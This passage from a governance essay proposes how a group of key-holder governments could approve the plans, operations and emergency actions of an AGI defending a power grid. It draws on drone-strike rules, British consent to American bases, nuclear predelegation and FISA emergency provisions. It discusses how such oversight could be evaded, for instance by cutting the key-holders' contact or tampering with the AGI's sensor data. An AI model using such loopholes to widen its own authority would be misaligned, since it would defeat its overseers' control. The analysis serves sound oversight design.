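A plan for defending the grid would set out the operations the AGI intends to run, the people they could affect, what might go wrong, and the alternatives it rejected. Many objectionable means first appear at this level, because an honest plan has to include a break-in abroad if later steps depend on it. A plan also shows combined effects that are easy to miss in separate requests.

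Plans are also few enough for the key-holders to read. Four operations of 5,000 actions each could reach them as one document instead of 20,000 requests. People may read plans more critically too, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests.

The main weakness of approving a plan is that plans change. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each has a 5 percent chance of needing a change once work begins. The AGI then has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of carrying out the whole plan as approved. Requiring the key-holders to approve every change would make the AGI stop and wait each time. But if the AGI may change anything as long as the plan still serves its purpose, the key-holders have in effect consented only to the goal.

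A workable rule would send a change back to the key-holders only if it mattered, which might mean that it added a target, used a new method, affected more people, or made a reversible step irreversible. In the example, a hundred plans would contain 2,000 steps and produce about 100 changes. If one change in ten met the test, the key-holders would decide on 100 plans and about 10 changes, or about 110 decisions in all.

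The key-holders' legal officer could apply that test rather than the leader, who has an interest in calling every change minor. As with updates to the model, the officer should compare each change with the version the key-holders approved.

A plan can also contain branches, such as "if the intruder moves to a supplier's network, warn the supplier and stop." Branches save time, but a plan with 300 of them could authorize almost anything, and few people would read it. It may be better to list the facts the plan depends on and let the approval lapse if one turns out to be false. If the plan depended on a hospital's backup generator working, for instance, the AGI would have to stop if it learned that the generator was broken.

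Some work never has a settled plan. An AGI defending a network against another AI may revise its approach every few seconds. For this kind of work, the key-holders would have to approve a set of responses, with firm limits on the harm those responses could do, and require separate consent for any operation that went further.

### Drone strikes in the United States

President Obama's 2013 rules for killing suspected terrorists outside conventional war zones used both consent to plans and consent to individual targets. The CIA and the Defense Department prepared operational plans for strikes and captures in different situations, according to The Intercept (2016). When the government released the rules, the ACLU highlighted their "nominations" process for individual targets. Several agencies reviewed each name, and the president decided if senior officials disagreed or if the target was an American.

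In October 2017 the Trump administration reportedly dropped the high-level review of each strike. Senior officials would instead approve plans for whole countries and review them once a year, according to the ACLU. Commanders could then decide on attacks within broad principles, as Gulf News reported when the rules came out in 2021. One principle was "near certainty" that a strike would not hurt civilians, but the rules allowed exceptions. The New York Times reported that plans for some countries kept this standard for women and children but required only "reasonable certainty" for men. An official who missed that exception in the annual plan might not get another chance to object before a strike.

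Strikes became more frequent in at least one country, Somalia, where US Africa Command reported 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Easier approval may have contributed, but the new rules also let the military target people who had no special skills or leadership role, and the administration had exempted much of Somalia from the 2013 rules months before replacing them.

President Biden suspended Trump's rules in January 2021 and required White House approval for strikes outside war zones. The military's first strike in Somalia under Biden, that July, did not have this approval, because commanders could already act on their own authority to defend partner forces. Biden's permanent rules, issued in 2022, generally required the president to approve individual targets but kept an exception for self-defense. Trump loosened the limits again in early 2025, and American forces carried out more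 than 100 strikes in Somalia that year.

None of these rules amounted to joint consent, because the approvers all worked for the president, who could overrule them or rewrite the rules. Presidents changed the level at which consent was required four times in twelve years, and the public did not see the 2013 rules until 2016 or the 2017 rules until 2021. An AGI's mandate should therefore state that level, so that a leader cannot move it from operations up to plans without the same vote as any other change to the mandate.

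### Britain and the American bombers

Britain's say over American bases on its territory is closer to joint consent, because one government can refuse the other. In January 1952 Winston Churchill and President Truman affirmed that using the bases in an emergency "would be a matter for joint decision", in a communiqué kept by the Truman Library (1952). They did not specify whether the joint decision would be about a war, a mission or a target. Five years later a member of Parliament asked whether this understanding covered an order that put American bombers on 15-minute alert. The prime minister replied that it covered the use of the bases, not the readiness of the forces there, according to Hansard (1957).

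The British government was still quoting the formula in May 1986 (Hansard, 1986). A month earlier, Margaret Thatcher had let American bombers fly from Britain to attack Libya. She agreed to strikes on specific targets clearly linked to terrorism and reserved her position on anything broader.

In June 2025 Britain said that the US would need its approval to bomb Iran from Diego Garcia, a joint base in the Indian Ocean. The US did not ask for approval, but told Britain about its strikes in advance and carried them out without using the base, according to TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role*.

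The following February, Britain reportedly refused to let the US use Diego Garcia or Fairford, an air base in southwestern England, for another attack on Iran (The New Arab, *UK reportedly blocks US request to use bases for Iran attack*, 2026). The US and Israel attacked on February 28 anyway. After Iran fired missiles and drones at countries across the region, Britain allowed the US to use both bases to destroy missiles in storage or at their launchers. Prime Minister Starmer told Parliament that the permission was "strictly limited to agreed defensive purposes" (*Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*, 2026).

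On March 20 the government extended the permission to cover missile sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). In April, however, The i Paper reported that Britain would refuse any request to bomb bridges or power plants from its bases, according to TRT World's *UK denies US use of British bases for attacks on Iran infrastructure*. In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reportedly approved further strikes that Britain classed as defensive, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*.

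The "defensive" limit was hard to apply to actual targets. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) points out that Iran had presumably used some of the same missile sites against Gulf states, Israel and American forces. Britain had allowed its bases to be used only to protect countries that had stayed out of the war. Read strictly, that permission did not let American pilots flying from Britain bomb a launcher that threatened only their own troops. The limit also covered the purpose of strikes more than how they were carried out. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that Britain's published legal summary did not mention the laws on how to fight.

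It is unclear whether British officials saw the targets. Ministers told Parliament that they considered permissions "case-by-case", which could refer to each mission or only to each type of operation. When a member asked whether Britain helped to select or verify targets, the defense ministry declined to comment on another country's operations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Iran* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *USA* (2026) records that when another member asked how the ministry defined "defensive operations", the ministry referred the member to the legal summary.

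Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against the strikes, doubts in its briefing *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026) that Britain could veto a particular mission. The bombers flew under a purely American chain of command, and some may have received their targets only after take-off, as bombers from Fairford did in the 2003 Iraq war. In joint air operations, a country can give one of its officers a "red card" to stop the use of its own aircraft, but the group thinks it unlikely that a British officer could stop the use of American aircraft.

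If the group is right, Britain consented to something like a plan, and the US chose the operations. Britain still bore some of the risk. Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned in July that any base used to attack Iran was a legitimate target. In October the US withdrew 12 bombers from Fairford over what an American official called a "sophisticated plot" to attack the base with drones, according to Turse (2026) in *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War*.

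Britain's refusal in February had some effect, because bombers from American bases have much farther to fly, but it could not prevent the war, since the US had other ways to attack. The smaller members of an Intelsat for AGI would be in a similar position. Even if they could keep an operation out of the data centers on their own territory, half of the project's computing power would be in the US. A veto over one resource prevents an operation only if the leader cannot do without that resource.

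### Paralysis and hold-up

The obvious objection to deeper consent is that nothing would get done. How serious this is depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose five key-holders decide independently, and each approves a sound plan 95 percent of the time.

| Votes needed | Chance that one sound plan passes | Chance that ten in a row pass |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 77% | 8% |
| Four of five | 98% | 80% |
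| Three of five | 99.9% | 99% |

Requiring unanimity at every stage would stop most long projects, while a four-of-five rule would delay some of them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible, lower-risk decisions and supermajorities for more serious ones, which would let most work continue. But a leader with three allies could then pass any plan that officials had labeled reversible.

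O'Keefe takes the objection about gridlock seriously, because Congress already struggles to pass ordinary laws. He replies that it is hard to see how automating the executive branch without closer oversight could avoid disaster. That is a reason to tolerate delay, but it does not show that Congress would approve useful systems in a reasonable time. His exemptions answer the objection better, because they would let many agencies adopt AI without asking Congress, and gridlock would delay only the most dangerous uses.

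The key-holders of the grid AGI could be just as selective. Reading logs and resetting passwords might need no consent beyond the mandate. For a campaign to remove an intruder, three of the five key-holders might have to consent to the plan. For cutting power to more than 1,000 customers, four might have to consent to the operation itself. If there were 12 plans and 30 operations a year, and each took two hours to study, every key-holder would spend 84 hours a year on them, or about ten working days. A sudden attack would still need a faster procedure.

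Deeper consent also means sharing secrets with more people. According to Drone Wars UK, the US Air Force hid nearly all of its Fairford flights from public trackers. It would not have wanted to be required to send its target lists to another government. Each key-holder could instead place one trusted officer with the AGI's operators and give that officer the power to stop an operation. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but each key-holder would then depend on its officer's judgment rather than its own.

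Key-holders can also refuse to approve a plan until they get an unrelated concession, just as they can with a renewal. This threat is most effective after others have put a lot of money and effort into the plan. A government that has prepared an operation for six months will concede a lot to get the last vote. The key-holders can reduce this risk by voting on a plan before the expensive work starts, and by letting it continue unless something important changes. Under a four-of-five rule, no single key-holder can block a plan, though two together still can.

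Hold-up can be hard to distinguish from an honest objection. Starmer reportedly refused the American request in February because of international law. But TWZ, citing The Times, linked the refusal to a dispute over who should control Diego Garcia. Both reasons may have played a part.

A leader can also put pressure on key-holders who refuse. President Trump mocked Starmer for his initial reluctance, according to Al-Monitor (2026). *Keir Starmer to ban US using British bases for strikes* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Trump later compared him to Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister remembered for appeasing Hitler. An ally that depends on the leader's country for its defense might withstand this once or twice a year, but probably not every week. This is another reason to ask for its consent only when the decision is important enough to risk a quarrel.

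## Acting in an emergency before consent is given

Standing authorization is easiest to defend when an attack could succeed before the key-holders have met. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that after breaking into one computer, criminal hackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second. The fastest took 27 seconds. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in one case hackers had copied data out of a network within four minutes. Four key-holders could hardly wake up, log in and read a request in half an hour, and an attacker with an AGI would presumably be faster than these criminals.

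A rival government might also have no rules requiring consent. If each side could disable the other's networks within minutes, the side that needed four signatures before acting would probably lose its networks first.

This is a good argument for approving some defensive acts in advance. The draft grid mandate already does so, since it lets the AGI isolate a device or reset a password as fast as it can. It is a weaker argument for letting the AGI do whatever it thinks the attack requires, because an attack as a whole can take much longer than its first step. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that AI agents helped an attacker do weeks of intrusion work in under ten hours, which is alarming for the defenders but still leaves enough time for a committee to meet.

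The rival's head start matters most if retaliating prevents harm that disconnecting a few machines would not. If both governments let their AGIs retaliate without asking, a false alarm could start a conflict that neither leader chose. A race to build a better weapon by next spring is not an emergency, because the key-holders can meet many times before then.

### When is waiting too costly?

Suppose the AGI sees signs of an attack, and the probability that the attack is real is p. Let L be the harm that acting now would prevent and waiting for a vote would not. Let M be the harm the act would do if the alarm were false. Acting first does less expected harm than waiting if

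p × L > (1 − p) × M, or p > M ÷ (L + M)

The table applies this to the power grid, with invented scores for the harm.

| Act | L | M | Confidence needed to act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a substation's control network | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Wipe the attacker's server abroad | 1,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Wipe the same server after isolating the substations | 100 | 4,000 | 98% |

Isolating the substations greatly reduces the harm of waiting for a vote on the server. If nothing will get worse while the key-holders meet, L is zero and no amount of confidence justifies acting before they vote. An official who wants to skip the vote should therefore have to explain what will happen in the next few hours if the AGI waits.

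FBI staff gave no such explanation when they demanded phone records in a hurry. *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (Fine, 2010) describes at least 722 letters that one FBI unit sent to phone companies between March 2003 and November 2006. The unit requested records on more than 2,000 numbers, usually citing "exigent circumstances", but in many cases there was no emergency. In most of the letters, it also said that subpoena requests were already with prosecutors, which was usually untrue.

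The practice began in New York after the September 11 attacks, when haste was easy to justify, and then spread to FBI headquarters. It became so routine that phone company employees working in the FBI's offices sometimes wrote the letters for FBI staff to sign. Some staff later told investigators that they had inherited the practice or thought someone else had approved the letters.

### Authority given in advance

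A Soviet attack on Washington could have killed President Eisenhower before he ordered a response. In late 1959 he approved instructions that let a few top commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him first, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

According to Burr (2001), who edited a later set of the declassified records, the instructions listed the attacks that could justify a nuclear response, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a major assault on a large American force abroad. Commanders had this authority only until they could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower tightened the wording himself because he worried that officers might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

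Commanders had the most freedom where a mistake would do the least damage. According to the National Security Archive, they could act alone against military targets, such as incoming bombers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. Otherwise they had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as the survival of their command allowed. If Soviet forces attacked American troops in Europe, a commander who could not reach the president could use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not automatically against Soviet territory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* adds that the commander had to warn his crews they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

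These conditions were careful but left serious risks. The instructions generally did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad, so a defeat by Soviet tanks could have led a commander to start a nuclear war. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate might start one "on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they still applied during the Cuban missile crisis, when the Air Force made the mistake of test-firing a long-range missile. A few months later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander could mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in 1964 McNamara recommended updated instructions that were "basically the same", and President Johnson approved them.

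That year, Johnson publicly denied that commanders had any such authority, so voters could not judge the arrangement. No commander ever used the authority, but the Soviet Union never launched the attacks on the list, so the lack of use is little evidence of how well the conditions would have worked.

The rule that authority ends once the president is reachable would suit an AGI, provided that losing contact with the key-holders never gives the AGI more authority than the mandate already allows. Otherwise, an attacker could expand the AGI's authority by cutting the key-holders' phone lines, and an official who would rather not ask them could do the same by making little effort to reach them.

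The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, which President Obama signed in 2012, gave similar advance authority for hacking. It let the defense secretary order an "Emergency Cyber Action" outside the government's networks if an attack left no time to ask the president. The action had to be nonlethal, no larger or longer than necessary, and unlikely to cause serious damage or provoke significant retaliation. The secretary had to report it as soon as feasible but did not need approval afterwards. President Trump rescinded the directive in his first term, according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*.

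### Acting first and asking afterwards

American surveillance law requires approval after emergency action. Title I of FISA normally requires a court order for each target, but in an emergency the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* lets the attorney general start surveillance without one if there is no time to get one and the facts would justify one. The attorney general must tell a judge at the time of the decision and apply for an order within seven days. Without an order, surveillance must stop when the government has the information it wanted, when the court refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

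If the court refuses, the government cannot use what it learned in any trial, hearing or other official proceeding. Federal officers also cannot use or disclose information about an American in any other way without that person's consent. The attorney general can make an exception if the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

These rules give officials a reason not to start surveillance that a judge would reject. But they are weaker because the attorney general, who started the surveillance, also checks that officials obey the ban, and because the wider ban on using the information covers only Americans.

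A more junior official gets less time to act without approval. When a foreigner under surveillance turns out to be in the United States, the head of an intelligence agency can continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours if stopping would endanger someone's life or safety. The agency must promptly notify the attorney general and ask for emergency authority. A mandate for an AGI could copy this by giving a duty officer minutes or hours and the key-holders days.

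The FBI's handling of phone records shows how approval after the fact can fail. From 2006, it issued 11 "blanket" letters to cover records it already had, some for more than three years. The law did not allow retroactive approval, and the FBI did not mention in any of the letters that it already had the records. After the inspector general's first report in 2007, the FBI reviewed what it held and deleted the records for nearly 20 percent of the phone numbers.

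In Japan, police normally need an independent commission's approval before they break into a server to stop a cyberattack, but in an emergency they need only notify it afterwards, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025). Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026) reports that the program began on October 1 and that the commission will assess whether the government acted appropriately. The commission's criticism of an emergency operation might improve later ones, but it would come too late to prevent that operation.

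### Emergency terms for an AGI

An AGI's mandate could combine a narrow advance authorization with a vote soon after it acts. Suppose four of the five key-holders must normally approve any power cut to more than 1,000 customers. An emergency clause might read as follows.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Triggers | An intruder is sending commands to grid equipment, or controls machines at two or more substations. No other event counts. |
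| Declaration | The duty officer and the key-holder on call must both confirm that a trigger has occurred. |
| Permitted acts | The AGI may isolate the utilities' own devices, even if up to 5,000 customers lose power, but no hospital may lose power. The engineers must be able to reverse each act within an hour. |
| Notice | All five key-holders receive the evidence and a list of the AGI's acts as soon as the emergency begins. |
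| Deadline | The emergency authority ends after six hours unless four key-holders ratify it. |
| Refusal | The authority ends at once. The engineers decide how to reconnect customers safely, and the AGI may not use information it collected under the emergency authority. |
| Repeat use | Nobody may declare another emergency over the same intruder and the same route into the network. |

Seven days would be far too long for this system, because each copy of the AGI might do seven months of thinking in that time. In six hours, each copy could do only about a week of thinking.

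The ban on repeat use prevents an official from declaring a new six-hour emergency every six hours. The key-holders' legal officer should decide whether the facts are new, since an official could otherwise declare another emergency by describing the same intruder in slightly different words.

Four people must be reachable within six hours, so each key-holder needs a deputy and a means of contact that does not depend on the grid. If an attack still prevents the vote, the authority ends and the engineers have to run the isolated substations by hand. That would be slow and might leave some people without power for longer, which is a drawback of the rule.

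### A network intrusion, hour by hour

In this invented attack, an intruder enters the grid through a company that maintains its equipment.

| Time | What happens | The AGI may proceed | The AGI must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | An intruder uses a stolen password on a control computer at one substation. | Isolate the computer and reset the password | No larger step is necessary yet |
| 02:12 | The intruder reaches three more substations through a supplier's maintenance link and starts switching off equipment. | Isolate the link's gateway and other devices, up to the limit of 1,000 customers | Isolating the remaining devices, which would leave 3,800 customers without power |
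| 02:20 | The duty officer and the on-call key-holder declare an emergency. All five key-holders receive notice. | Isolate the remaining devices | Cutting power to a hospital or to more than 5,000 customers |
| 03:30 | The AGI traces the attack to the supplier's server. | Warn the supplier, which can disconnect the server itself | Entering the server, even if the supplier agrees, because it is outside the mandate |
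| 04:30 | The supplier finds that the commands came from a rented server abroad. | Save the evidence and draft a plan for the key-holders | Entering, disabling or wiping the foreign server |
| 06:00 | Four key-holders ratify the power cuts. They let the AGI examine the supplier's server with its consent, but reject a plan to wipe the foreign one. | Keep the devices isolated while engineers repair them, and examine the supplier's server | Any action against the foreign server |
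| 08:20 | The six-hour deadline arrives. | Continue only what the key-holders ratified | Everything else outside the ordinary mandate |

The harmful delay is the eight minutes before the declaration, when the intruder can still switch off equipment. The key-holders could remove this delay by letting the AGI act on a trigger without asking anyone, but then a false alarm could cut off 3,800 customers. They might accept that risk if engineers could restore power within minutes, and refuse it if restoring power took most of the hour.

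Waiting for consent before acting on the foreign server does much less harm. By 04:30 the AGI has cut the intruder's route into the network, and the intruder could probably rent another server within minutes anyway. The server might also belong to a clinic that doesn't know hackers are using it.

If the intruder returned through the same link at noon, the duty officer could not start another six-hour emergency. The AGI could still isolate devices under its ordinary mandate, but the key-holders would have to approve any larger action.

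### Who declares the emergency?

Whoever declares the emergency can give the AGI powers that the key-holders have not yet voted on, so the person who wants to use those powers should not be able to declare it alone. In Japan, the prime minister can call in the military by designating a sophisticated foreign attack a "specified incident", but normally needs the approval of both the National Public Safety Commission and the independent commission.

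For the grid, the five key-holders could take turns on call, a week at a time. A leader might wait until an ally was on call, but would gain only six hours and a short list of reversible acts. The utilities' engineers should confirm the trigger from instruments that the AGI does not control. Otherwise, the AGI could gain emergency powers because it misread its sensors or because an official altered its data.

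Emergency powers also tend to grow with use. The original surveillance act, in the Statutes at Large, gave the attorney general 24 hours to apply to the court. That limit was still in the U.S. Code (1994), but it is now seven days. The longer period may be reasonable, because a careful application takes time, but surveillance can now last seven times as long without a court's approval.

Governments also ask for broader powers when the existing ones fail to prevent an attack. Japan's new program can monitor communications that enter, leave or pass through the country, but not those between people in Japan. On November 9, less than six weeks after the program began, the government and ruling parties responded to a series of data breaches by starting serious talks on including domestic communications, according to *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026). Their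 concern may be justified, but a government can make the same argument for broader powers after every breach.

The key-holders should not be able to add triggers or powers during an emergency. An auditor could review each use of the emergency clause within a month and check whether the trigger occurred. The clause could also lapse after three uses in 90 days unless four key-holders vote to restore it, which would help show when the exception has become routine. An attacker could deliberately trigger three emergencies to make the clause lapse, but the AGI would still have its ordinary powers, and the key-holders could vote that same day to restore the clause.

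### Acts that cannot be undone

If the key-holders refuse consent at 08:00, operators can reconnect a substation that the AGI disconnected, but they cannot restore a server that it wiped at 05:00. When the act cannot be undone, the key-holders would gain little by refusing, and might expose their government to legal claims by admitting that it had no authority, so most would probably ratify the act. American law avoids this pressure in covert action by banning presidential findings that approve an action after the fact. The German parliament can at least order troops home if it rejects an urgent deployment.

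Whether an act is reversible depends on its wider effects as well as on whether the affected machine can be restored. Engineers can restore power after two hours, but they cannot restore the health of someone harmed when a home ventilator stopped. Disabling a foreign server for an hour might do no lasting damage, but the foreign government could retaliate within that hour. A search is only partly reversible. If the key-holders refuse to ratify one, the government can delete the copies of the AGI that read the results, but this helps only if those copies have not already shared what they found.

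A rule that allows only reversible acts would be too strict for missile defense, because shooting down a missile is irreversible and there is no time for a vote. The key-holders could write a separate mandate for unmanned missiles heading toward the country, much as Eisenhower gave commanders the most freedom over distant military targets. An interceptor could still hit the wrong object, so that mandate would need its own tests and limits.

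Retaliation is different, because a mistake could start a war and a delayed response can still punish the attacker if the country's forces survive. The harder problem, which Eisenhower faced, is that an attack might kill the people who have to decide. Naming successors in several places would address much of this problem without giving the decision to an AGI.
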